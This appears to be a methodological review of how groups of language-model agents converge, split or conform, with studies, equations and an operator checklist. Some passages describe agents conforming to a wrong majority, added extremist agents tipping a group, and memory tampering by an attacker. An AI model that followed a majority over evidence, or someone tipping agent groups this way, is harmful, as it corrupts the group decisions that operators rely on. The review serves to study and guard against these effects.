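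The outcome also depended on the model, the language and the question. GPT-3.5 agents in English also split at 1.0, about 69 to 31, but nearly all held mild positions. In Japanese, all 100 GPT-3.5 agents ended mildly against AI rights at either setting. On the career question, GPT-4 agents split at both settings in English, while every agent in Japanese finished neutral. Checking the exposure rule is therefore of little use unless the operator also tests the model, language and question that the real group will use.

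In Ohagi's results, the final distribution barely changed when agents read one or ten others instead of five. This doesn't support Ohagi's summary, which also lists the number of discussion partners as influential. The number did affect how agents updated, since an agent that read only one other gave relatively more weight to its own previous stance.

### Where the agents start

Ohagi next started 60 of the agents mildly in favor of AI rights and ten at each of the other stances. At 0.5, the group agreed that AI absolutely must have rights, the opposite extreme from before. At 1.0, the group still split, but almost 80% of the agents ended at the extreme in favor, compared with 45% when they had started evenly spread. A large enough starting majority could evidently overcome GPT-4's own leaning.

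An operator can estimate in advance how large the majority has to be. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked it to choose. The researchers describe the state of the group by its net opinion, $m$, counting each supporter of the first opinion as +1 and each supporter of the second as -1.

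Evenly split groups of Gemma 3 27B agents consistently moved toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 of the 50 agents started out favoring biological sex classification, some of the 25 runs ended at one extreme and some at the other. When 45 did, nearly every run ended with the group supporting biological sex classification. Llama 3.1 8B groups always ended up supporting gender self-identification. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended up supporting renewable energy regardless of the starting split.

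Two numbers explain most of these differences. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed nearly the same curve:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\bigr\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the pull toward the majority and $h$ is the model's own leaning. A group can get stuck on the side it would not have chosen from an even start if $\beta$ is above 1 and the size of $h$ is below

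$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}$$

At $\beta=2$ the limit is 0.27, so a group with $h=0.1$ can get stuck. If the group were evenly split, each agent would choose the opinion it leans toward about 60% of the time. If only five of the 50 agents held that opinion, each agent would choose it only 6% of the time. The group would then settle with about two agents holding it, whereas a group that started evenly split would adopt it almost unanimously. If $h$ were 0.3, above the limit, the group that started with five would also move to that opinion.

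An operator can estimate $\beta$ and $h$ without running a group, by showing one agent invented lists with different splits and recording its choices. The prediction seems fairly reliable. De Marzo and colleagues took 20 pairs of opinions for each model and started ten runs per pair with 95% of the agents on the wrong side. They found that the limit correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60% of the pairs fell in the risky range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

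These agents saw no arguments, had no memory, and were not shown their own current opinion, so agents in a real discussion probably conform less. An operator should run the test with the group's actual prompt and sample messages instead of bare labels.

An operator who assigns positions also needs to check that the agents hold them. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports 480 debates in which one agent received an assigned position on whether climate change has human or natural causes. On a scale from 0 (natural) to 6 (human), the average starting rating was 5.94 for agents assigned the human side, 3.86 for those assigned a neutral position and 2.59 for those assigned the natural side. On the scale from -1 to +1, these are stances of +0.98, +0.29 and -0.14. An operator who planned a balanced panel with one agent of each kind would get one agent strongly on the human side, one mildly on the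 human side and one near neutral. Ratings from agents without an assignment varied by model, averaging 5.91 with GPT-6 Luna and 4.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### What the instructions say

Personas can change how much an agent listens. Ohagi told every GPT-4 agent either that it was stubborn and always thought it was right, or that it was easily swayed and assumed others were correct. A regression then estimated how far an agent's next stance depended on its own previous stance and on the average of the stances it read. (The weights are standardized, so they need not add up to 1.)

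| Persona | Weight on own stance | Weight on others' stances |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Easily swayed | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Groups of stubborn agents had almost the same spread of stances after ten turns as at the start. Their stubbornness kept them from polarizing, but it would presumably also have kept a group that started in two hostile camps divided. Groups of easily swayed agents ended up about where groups without personas did, even though their weights were very different. A persona can therefore change individual updates a lot without changing the group much.

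Less conspicuous lines in a prompt can matter too. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studied groups where 80% of the agents privately opposed the view that seemed to prevail. The full prompt included a statement of how much support the group appeared to give that view and a goal of fitting in. Removing the goal lowered these dissenters' conformity rate from 87% to 65% for GPT-4o, from 82% to 72% for Qwen3 235B, and from 64% to 52% for GPT-4o-mini. Removing the statement about the group's support lowered it by only 2 to 5 points. An operator should delete any line about fitting in, but this won't make the agents independent. DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi agents conformed more than 83% of the time under every version of the prompt.

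The opposite problem arises when agents have to argue for an assigned side. In an experiment with GPT-6-sol, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had some agents open the discussion by arguing for their assigned side. None had left that side by the end, but 47% switched when the program hid their own earlier turns from them during the final private survey. Hiding the turns of a peer on the same side instead made no difference. When the program assigned a side but never showed it to the agent, 56% finished on the other side, the same share as with no assignment.

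The agents seem to have been consistent with their own words more than loyal to a camp. A debate that opens with assigned speeches and keeps them in the prompt may therefore produce two camps that look entrenched whatever the arguments. If the operator wants the discussion to change minds, agents should choose their own opening positions or answer the final question without their own speeches in the prompt.

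There is much less evidence on the effect of stated reasons. Ohagi removed them from the GPT-4 discussions at the 0.5 setting, so agents exchanged only their stances. Two of the three runs then split into camps and one converged on mild opposition, whereas the group had been close to unanimous when agents gave reasons. Reasons may help a group converge, but three runs with mixed results are a poor basis for a rule.

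A short rehearsal can show whether a set of instructions makes agents too agreeable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests comparing how often agents criticize a proposal when they work alone and when they work in a group. The operator could plant a known error in a plan, ask each agent to review it alone, and then repeat the review with approving comments from other agents in the prompt. If the agents miss the error more often the second time, the instructions or the model are making them too agreeable. The paper warns that such tendencies may shift once agents face real stakes and incomplete information, so a good result in rehearsal is only mild reassurance.

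### Agents that never change their minds

Some agents in a group may hold fixed positions, either by design, as with a permanent critic, or because an outsider added them. Chen and colleagues tested how far a few such agents can move a group. In the runs with five extremists among 104 agents, each agent had about six neighbors and the group discussed a congressional election for up to five rounds. On a seven-point scale, the group's mean moved toward the extremists' ratings by 2.78 points with GPT-5.5, 2.86 with Qwen3.6-Plus and 2.89 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it moved only 0.90 points, because the agents shifted by 2.5 points in the first round and then mostly went back.

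As in the runs with ten extremists described earlier, the extremists' own fixed ratings explain only a small part of these shifts. Two ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are at most 6 points apart, so the most that five fixed ratings could contribute is

$$\frac{5}{104}\times 6\approx 0.29$$

Chen and colleagues calculate that the actual contribution is 0.20 points. The other agents account for about 93% of the shift in the first three models and 78% in Claude.

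It is less clear what moved those other agents. The researchers compared the final ratings with ratings from before the discussion, but never ran the same discussion without extremists. This omission looks serious because adding extremists barely changed the result in a financial-crisis scenario with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other agents moved by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. One agent in 104 may be enough to tip such a group, but the results would look the same if the agents had alarmed each other by discussing mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses, and the extremists had hardly mattered.

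The epidemic scenario is harder to explain in that way. Willingness to be vaccinated started at 5.3 and fell by 3.0 points, toward the position of extremists who rejected every health measure. The same model seems unlikely to have reached that score without their influence.

The extremists' placement had a modest effect in that scenario. Chen and colleagues put the five extremists at random positions, at the best-connected positions or in a cluster. They also varied whether agents kept spreading a message indefinitely or eventually stopped. The mean shift was between 3.11 and 3.37 points in five of the six combinations. It reached 3.66 when the extremists were well connected and agents eventually stopped spreading messages. When agents never stopped, well-connected positions produced no larger shift than random ones. The number of neighbors varies little in the type of network they used,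 so this was a weak test of placement. A group with one agent that everybody reads could behave very differently.

The same study has one experiment with a proper baseline, in which agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Adding agents that always defected lowered the cooperation rate from 0.954 to 0.830 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 with GLM-4.7. If there were again five such agents, their own moves would account for a drop of only about 0.05 with GPT-5.5, and most of the drop would have come from other agents cooperating less. This is decent evidence that a fixed minority can change how the rest behave, although it concerns moves in a game, not opinions.

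De Marzo and colleagues also added fixed agents to a running group, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 fixed agents tipped a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents, and the group stayed tipped after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents moved the group only while they were present. For some pairs of opinions, the number of fixed agents needed to tip the group was below 10% of the number of ordinary agents. No single safe share applies to every group, but the operator can calculate a threshold for a particular model and question from the same $\beta$ and $h$ as before.

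### How many agents there are

In Ohagi's experiments, groups of ten agents converged on one stance in every setting, including those in which larger groups split. Ohagi's conclusion that group size does not matter therefore holds for the groups of 25, 50 and 100, but not for the groups of ten. The likely reason is that each agent read five others whatever the group's size. In a group of ten, that is more than half of its peers, so every agent kept meeting opponents under any exposure rule. In a group of 100, the rule can select five peers who are all on one side. A check of a planned group should include the share of the group that each agent reads.

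Group size can have a less obvious effect when agents talk in pairs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents played a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would pick each word given every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities instead of querying the model each time.

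They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. As groups grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word, until beyond a certain size every group that reached agreement chose it. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was:

| Agents in the group | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

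The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also change which word the agents favored. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

An operator who first tested three GPT-4o agents would have seen a nearly even split between outcomes and might have concluded that the full group would have no leaning. A pilot should therefore use the planned group size, or several smaller sizes if the full one is too expensive. The game measures which word a group agrees on, not polarization, and the agents exchanged no arguments. However, larger groups also showed stronger leanings in a version where agents gave short justifications, which makes it more plausible that the effect carries over to discussions.

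### Larger camps and stronger models

When one side has more speakers, an undecided agent may side with the majority. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for this in 2,000 debates on five topics, including basic income and the death penalty. A neutral agent running on GPT-4o watched agents argue for and against a proposal and picked the most persuasive speaker after each of three turns. Half of the comparison varied the number of speakers on each side, and the other half varied capability by putting a larger and a smaller model from the same provider on opposite sides.

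| Speakers in favor | Speakers against | Turns won by the side in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Two, larger model | One, larger model | 64% |
| One, larger model | Two, larger model | 39% |
| One, larger model | One, smaller model | 74% |
| One, smaller model | One, larger model | 40% |
| Two, smaller model | One, larger model | 42% |

The first two rows don't show that the neutral agent was drawn to the majority, though Choi and colleagues read them as conformity. The agent was choosing a speaker, and the larger side had two of the three. Random picks would have given the side in favor 67% of the turns in the first row and 33% in the second, and the actual figures are slightly less lopsided. In another 600 debates with ratios of up to eight to one, the researchers found that larger majorities won more often, but random picks would produce that pattern too.

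The results for stronger models are more convincing. With one speaker on each side, random picks would give 50%, and the larger model did clearly better than that whichever side it was on. It won 58% of the turns when two smaller models opposed it. The models included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the size of the advantage may differ for newer models. An operator who mixes models should still check that the strongest ones aren't all on one side, because the group could adopt their position for reasons that have little to do with the question.

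This also bears on how a group reaches its final decision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that voting may protect a group against a single agent's failure but leaves it exposed to majority bias, while a judge can weigh contributions with more nuance. But the debates suggest that a judge may favor whichever side argues more fluently. Repeating the debate with the models swapped between the two sides would reveal this.

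### Agents that learn whom to trust

Some plans let agents rate one another, or keep a memory of who has been helpful. Even if everyone reads everyone at first, such a group can build its own echo chambers. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with mathematical agents that hold opinions on several issues and keep a distrust score for every other agent. When one agent states an opinion, the listener updates both its own opinion and its distrust of the speaker. The direction and strength of the opinion change depend on

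$$F_w=\bigl(1-2\Phi(h_\mu)\bigr)\frac{g(h_w)}{Z},\qquad Z=\Phi(h_w)+\Phi(h_\mu)-2\,\Phi(h_w)\,\Phi(h_\mu)$$

Here $h_w$ is positive if the listener already agrees with the statement, $h_\mu$ is positive if it distrusts the speaker, and $\Phi$ and $g$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. For example, a listener that mildly disagrees might have $h_w=-0.5$. If it trusts the speaker ($h_\mu=-1$), $F_w$ is +0.65 and the listener moves toward the speaker's opinion. If it distrusts the speaker ($h_\mu=+1$), $F_w$ is -0.38 and it moves away. If it has no view of the speaker ($h_\mu=0$), its opinion does not change.

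Distrust falls after agreement and rises after disagreement. Two agents that disagree early on come to distrust each other, start learning in opposite directions and then find more to disagree about. In simulations of 100 agents with random starting opinions, this feedback was enough to produce two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the rest. When the researchers added meaningless labels, A and B, and made many agents more tolerant of their own label, the camps could form by label instead.

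The rule is sensible for a single listener, because if someone is wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions, the best response is to believe the opposite of what they say. The problem arises when the listener treats disagreement as evidence that the speaker is wrong.

Caticha and colleagues tested a language model on single updates but not in a group. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. In the opinion test, the model had information on how accurate the speaker had been over twenty earlier questions. That may be why it moved away from a speaker while Yang's agents never moved away from a hostile neighbor, since a hostile tone is little evidence of whether the neighbor is right.

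No one has yet run the full experiment with language models, so this warning is plausible but unconfirmed. Acting on it takes little effort, however. If agents must keep trust scores, the operator can base them on questions with known answers instead of on agreement, and can check that no score ever stops an agent from reading another. An attacker can also tamper with a lasting memory, which is another reason to keep it small.

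### Checklist

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that a factor changes where a group of language-model agents ends up. The last column gives the main reason for each rating.

| What to check | Warning sign | Evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rule | Agents mostly read stronger versions of their own view | Moderate | Large effect in GPT-4 groups, but only three runs per setting, and none on the career question in Japanese |
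| Share of the group each agent reads | A small share, all from one side | Weak | Rests on Ohagi's groups of ten |
| Starting majority | A majority large enough to hold the group on the side it would not otherwise choose | Strong for bare choices, moderate for discussions | Nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, but without arguments or memory |
| Assigned positions | Measured stances that differ from the assigned ones | Strong that they differ | 480 debates, all on one topic |
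| Personas | Every agent is stubborn | Moderate | Stances barely moved, but on one older model |
| Goals in the prompt | Instructions to fit in | Moderate | Removing them lowered conformity by 9 to 22 points in three models, while others conformed anyway |
| Opening speeches | Agents argue an assigned side and keep seeing their own words | Moderate | A very clear effect, but on one model |
| Stated reasons | Agents exchange stances alone | Weak | Two of three runs split |
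| Fixed agents | Any agent that can't change its position | Moderate | Groups shifted in several studies, but the opinion tests by Chen and colleagues had no discussion without extremists |
| Number and placement of fixed agents | Fixed agents in well-connected positions | Weak | One, five and ten extremists gave the same result, and placement mattered in one combination of six |
| Group size | A pilot much smaller than the planned group | Strong for word choices, weak for polarization | Four models and eleven pairs of words, while Ohagi's groups behaved differently only at ten agents |
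| Stronger models | The most capable models all on one side | Moderate | Consistent in 2,000 debates, but with older models and a single neutral agent |
| Number of speakers per side | One side has most of the speakers | Weak | Random picks could explain the debate results |
| Trust scores | Agents gain trust by agreeing | Theoretical | Camps formed among mathematical agents, and a language model was tested only on single updates |
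| Number of discussion partners | None known | None | The final distribution barely changed between one, five and ten |

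## Separating the effect of discussion from a model's own leanings

If ten agents discuss a question for 20 rounds and end up closer together than they began, they may have persuaded one another, but they might also have converged without the discussion. An agent playing a skeptic can drift back toward its model's default view. An agent that sees its own earlier ratings can repeat them more firmly each time, and some answers change by chance. If all ten agents drift toward a stance of +0.5 for reasons unrelated to the discussion, a chart of their stances will look the same as if they had persuaded one another.

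### A baseline in five steps

The way to find out is to run the same agents without the discussion.

1. Run a no-discussion control. Question the same agents, with the same personas and questionnaire, as often as in the discussion, but never show them one another's messages. If agents in the discussion see their own earlier ratings, agents in the control should see theirs too.
2. Compare the end of the discussion with the end of the control, not with its own beginning. For any measure $M$ and last round $T$, the effect of discussion is $M_{\text{discussion}}(T)-M_{\text{control}}(T)$.
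3. Vary the starting opinions. Start some groups mostly in favor, some mostly against and some evenly divided. If they all finish in the same place, the model's own view is probably deciding the outcome.
4. Repeat every version, and match the runs. Nasim and Fay used the same networks, personas and starting attitudes in every condition, so that an unusual draw could not pass for an effect. The number of repeats depends on how small an effect would matter.
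5. Do all of this again with a second model.

The right control depends on the question. Nasim and Fay wanted to measure the effect of a persuasion campaign, so they compared it with runs in which the agents talked without a campaign. This comparison isolates the effect of the campaign but not the effect of discussion. It was still useful, because it showed that about two fifths of the change that seemed to come from two competing campaigns on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism also occurred without them.

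### Six models with and without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran a no-discussion control for their electric-vehicle experiment. The ten personas ranged from a rural mechanic with doubts about the cars to an enthusiastic early adopter. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read all the statements from the previous round, wrote a new one and filled in the questionnaire. The standard deviation of their stances started at 0.47.

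| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | -0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | -0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | -0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | -0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

(Only the GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 control figures appear directly in the study. The other four follow from the differences it reports.)

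A simple before-and-after comparison would have given the wrong effect of discussion for all three models. Disagreement among Claude Opus 5 agents fell by two thirds during discussion, but it fell just as much without it. For GPT-4.1, the spread fell by 0.13 during discussion, which is half the real effect because these agents move apart when left alone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the comparison would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The spread fell from 0.47 to 0.36 during discussion but fell 0.09 further in the control, so discussion seems to have preserved some disagreement. With five discussion runs per model, that difference could be partly luck.

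Agents in the control neither wrote statements nor read them. Writing could itself matter, because the GPT-6-sol agents described earlier tended to stay consistent with their own speeches. A third set of runs, in which agents write statements but don't read anyone else's, would separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading.

### Committed personas

The same researchers then gave five agents strongly favorable personas and five strongly opposed ones, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity. They tracked how far agents moved and how many stayed on their assigned side:

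$$D=\frac1n\sum_i |x_i(T)-x_i(0)|,\qquad S=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}x_i(T)=\operatorname{sign}x_i(0)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the mean displacement, and $S$ is the sign retention, the share of agents whose stance has the same sign at the end as at the start. The two measures can diverge because an agent can move far without changing sign (+0.7 to +0.1) or change sign with a small move (+0.1 to -0.1).

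| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with | Displacement without | Displacement with | Sign retention with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

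Without discussion, every agent on all five models kept its side. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did. About 20% crossed to the other side, so the rest presumably ended at exactly neutral. The difference between the two conditions is fairly convincing evidence that these agents influenced each other, although it rests on three runs.

Discussion had a large effect here on the spread of views among Claude Opus 5 agents, but almost none when the agents had milder personas. This is probably because the agents dropped the milder personas even without discussion, which left little disagreement for discussion to remove. A model's susceptibility to discussion, measured with one set of personas, may therefore be a poor predictor of its susceptibility with another.

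The control also changes the interpretation of an earlier example, in which GPT-4.1's favorable camp moved from +0.67 to +0.91 during discussion. GPT-4.1 agents spread out even further when they never heard from one another. The outward movement therefore probably came from the model and its personas rather than from the camp radicalizing itself, and discussion, if anything, restrained it.

### Choosing whom to hear, and group labels

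In another version with the original personas, each agent named the peers it took seriously, based only on what they had written, and then heard only from those peers. The researchers calculated a homophily index, which is an agent's average distance from the peers it dropped minus its average distance from those it kept. For example, if an agent at +0.5 keeps peers at +0.3 and +0.7 and drops peers at -0.5 and -0.7, its average distance is 1.1 from the dropped peers and 0.2 from the kept ones, so the index is +0.9.

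GPT-4.1 had an index of +0.49, Claude Sonnet 5 +0.33 and Gemini 3.7 Flash +0.17. The other three models were close to zero, so stance had little effect on which peers their agents chose. GPT-4.1 groups ended with a spread of 0.44 when agents chose their peers and 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. Both are well below the 0.60 they reached alone, so even discussion among mostly like-minded agents reduced disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also preferred similar peers, but their final spread was slightly smaller when they chose (0.31) than when they didn't (0.36).

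The condition with the largest effect gave agents group labels based on their first stance, described each group's position and made agents give more weight to their own group. Agents could also change groups. GPT-4.1's spread rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the study describes as outright polarization. The labels made a big difference compared with ordinary discussion, but almost none compared with the control, where the spread reached 0.60. A plausible explanation is that the labels stopped agents from influencing each other across groups, so they drifted apart as they would have alone.

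The results for Claude Sonnet 5 are better evidence that labels can sustain a division. With labels, its spread stayed at 0.47, compared with 0.36 in ordinary discussion and 0.27 in the control. Because the labels came with stated positions and extra weight, we can't tell which of the three was responsible.

### Measuring how much one agent moves another

Yang measured influence directly, with a quantity called the coupling gain. The experimenter gives an agent an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, tells it a neighbor's opinion and asks for its updated view. The experimenter then repeats this with the neighbor at other points on the scale and everything else unchanged. The coupling gain $\gamma$ is the slope of the line relating the agent's updated opinion to the neighbor's. If an agent at 50 answers 44 when the neighbor is at 20 and 56 when the neighbor is at 80, then

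$$\gamma=\frac{56-44}{80-20}=0.20$$

An agent that ignores its neighbor has a gain of 0, and one that adopts the neighbor's opinion completely has a gain of 1. The values, over 20 repeats, were:

| Model | Coupling gain |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |

Rewording the prompt or replacing the neighbor with an impersonal number barely changed the gains. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbor and 0.50 with a bare number. The measure therefore captures how strongly an agent reacts to new information in its prompt, which need not involve deference to another agent.

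In six-agent discussions conducted in ordinary prose, DeepSeek groups stayed far apart, although they might be expected to converge most easily. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, the models with the two lowest gains, had average final spreads of only 3.0 and 4.6 points, while groups on the other three models ended with spreads of 59 to 76. These larger figures are too high to be standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 100, so the spread is probably the gap between the highest and lowest opinions.

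In the discussions, unlike in the measurement, agents exchanged arguments instead of numbers and faced several others at once. The switch to prose explains part of the reversal. When a single neighbor gave an argument in prose, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27, which puts the two in the same order as in the discussions. Facing a group had a further effect, as the pull of a group writing in prose was 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for DeepSeek.

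The classical models don't easily explain DeepSeek's drop from 0.27 to almost nothing. In all of them, an agent adds up or averages what its neighbors say, so five neighbors who agree should move it at least as much as one does. Yang suggests that agents may respond to whether a group agrees, not just to the sum of its opinions, but the evidence is still limited. Across 15 models, those more responsive to a single neighbor's number tended to be less responsive to a group, but the correlation of -0.48 could be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

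The pull measured with a group predicted the outcome fairly well. Across 16 models, it had a correlation of -0.70 with the final spread, accounting for about half of the variation. One of them, Mixtral-8x22B, had a strong group pull but did not converge. To use this measure, an operator should show an agent several messages in the format the real group will use. Showing it only a bare number from one neighbor takes less compute but can rank the models in the wrong order.

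### Testing for the model's own prior

Yang also made a test out of varied starting opinions. Let $m_0$ be a group's mean opinion at the start, $p$ the answer the model gives by itself (its prior) and $m^*$ the group's final mean. If agents average their opinions but the prior also pulls on them, then

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p$$

where $\kappa$ runs from 0, for no pull, to 1, for a group that ends at the prior wherever it began. An operator starts several groups at different means and plots the final means against the initial ones. The slope of the line is $1-\kappa$. The average shift, which Yang calls the bias, is $\kappa(p-m_0)$.

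Take the question of what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, to which the right answer is 71:

| Slope | A group starting at 15 ends at | A group starting at 90 ends at | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 90 | The group keeps its own mean |
| 0.5 | 43 | 80.5 | Half average, half prior |
| 0 | 71 | 71 | The prior decides |

Factual questions like this one solve a problem with opinion scales. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the prior is near 0, the bottom of the scale, so one might suspect that groups end there only because they can go no lower. An answer of 71 can attract groups from both directions. Yang ran three such questions three times each, with these slopes:

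| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups found the right answer regardless of where they started. Gemini groups stayed close to their starting mean, which would be worrying in a review team because a wrong majority would stay wrong.

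On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, all four models that Yang tested had slopes near 1 and biases of about one point or less. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, groups finished lower than averaging predicts, by 28 points for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5, 6.5 for DeepSeek and less than one for Gemini. Chuang and colleagues had earlier found that networks of agents converged on scientifically accurate views. Yang reinterprets that result, arguing that on settled facts such consensus comes mainly from the model's prior, and only on some models.

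A slope of 1 also results when no agent changes its mind, so it indicates averaging only if the spread has fallen. The bias alone is not enough, because it is zero whenever the prior equals the average starting point, however strong the prior's pull. A slope near 0 is possible even when discussion helped, since agents may have persuaded each other of the right answer. The no-discussion control can show whether they did.

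The slope can also exceed 1, although the formula doesn't allow for it. If a group starting at 40 ends at 0 and one starting at 60 ends at 100, the slope is 5, and the groups are exaggerating their initial majorities. De Marzo and colleagues saw groups do this.

### Estimating the prior from past discussions

An operator who has only the records of finished discussions can fit an equation to them. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* did this for groups of 30 agents on three families of open models. In its simplest form the equation is

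$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_n\,\bar x_{N(i)}(t)+\lambda_s\,x_i(t)+\lambda_0\,x_i(0)+\lambda_b\,b$$

Here $\bar x_{N(i)}$ is the mean stance of the agents that agent $i$ reads, and $b$ is the stance that the model leans toward. The four weights add up to 1. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the weights were 0.004 for the neighbors, 0.669 for the agent's current stance, 0.038 for its first stance and 0.289 for the lean, with $b=+0.85$. Suppose that every agent in such a group starts at -0.5. Since they all agree, averaging would leave them there, but the equation gives

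$$0.711\times(-0.5)+0.289\times 0.85\approx-0.11$$

after a single step. The whole group would abandon a unanimous view without anyone arguing against it.

Adding the lean helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, reducing the error in predicting the group's mean by up to 88%. Neighbors mattered more in some of the other combinations. For Gemma 3 on gun control, their weight was 0.165, forty times Llama's.

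A fit like this is weaker evidence than a control, because the term for the model's own leaning also includes anything else that shifts all the agents' scores in the same direction, such as a scorer that rates every text slightly too favorably.

Brockers and colleagues have better evidence that the lean comes from training. They tested six models by having pairs of agents discuss twelve statements. Opinions moved mostly in the first round or two, and usually toward the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. The researchers then retrained Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, making one version for each of five opinions. Agents trained and instructed to disagree strongly that climate change is important drifted toward disagreement, unlike agents given the same instruction on the other models. The discussion format stayed the same, so the retraining must have changed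 which opinion the agents drifted toward.

The model's own lean explained more of the movement than any other single factor on all six models. The estimated effect of the other agent tended to be larger on GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, though partly because these agents moved little in any direction.

### Do agents polarize unprompted?

Yang argues that two camps of agents do not move apart unless someone induces them to. In a simplified version of the argument, the gap between two equal camps is multiplied each round by

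$$g=1+2\gamma\beta q$$

where $q$ is the share of an agent's connections that lead to the other camp, and $\beta$ describes the reaction to opponents. It is negative if agents move toward them and positive if they move away. With $\gamma=0.4$ and $q=0.5$, a gap of 60 points shrinks to 36 after one round if $\beta=-1$, stays at 60 if $\beta=0$ and grows to 72 if $\beta=0.5$. None of Yang's five models had a positive $\beta$.

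Simulations with two communities were consistent with this. Ordinary agents reduced the gap to 38% to 55% of its original size. Agents instructed to favor confirming views kept it at 102% to 109%, so even they hardly widened it.

I would give the measurements more weight than the general claim, but the measurements still leave two concerns. Groups running on three of Yang's five models stayed far apart when they argued in prose, even though they weren't told to be biased. They did not polarize further, but an operator who needs agreement would have much the same problem. Agents may also move away from others for reasons besides hostility. Caticha and colleagues tested a language model that moved away from speakers with a record of being wrong, though only in single updates.

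In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four like-minded agents mostly compromised, which is also some evidence against spontaneous polarization. The average change has a 95% interval of roughly -0.33 to +0.15 points on the scale from -3 to +3, so a large outward shift is unlikely on average, but a small one is possible. Movement toward the center was clearer in preliminary runs, where the agreed position moved 0.58 points inward. It also depended on how the agents' profiles were worded, and one wording gave an average change of -0.44 points.

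Liu and colleagues tested five instructions by pairing each run with one that lacked the instruction. Only one instruction had a clear effect. Telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up lowered the final mean by 0.23 points. The experiment had no silent control, so it can measure the effect of adding an instruction to a discussion but not the effect of the discussion itself.

Starting all agents from a neutral opinion is the strictest test of whether they create a division. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran this test for 30 rounds, and the final spread of opinions was about 0.03 whether agents heard everyone or chose their peers. The homophily index was also close to zero, but this was almost inevitable because the agents held nearly the same opinion. Small differences did not grow in this test, but it doesn't show what would happen to agents that begin with real disagreements.

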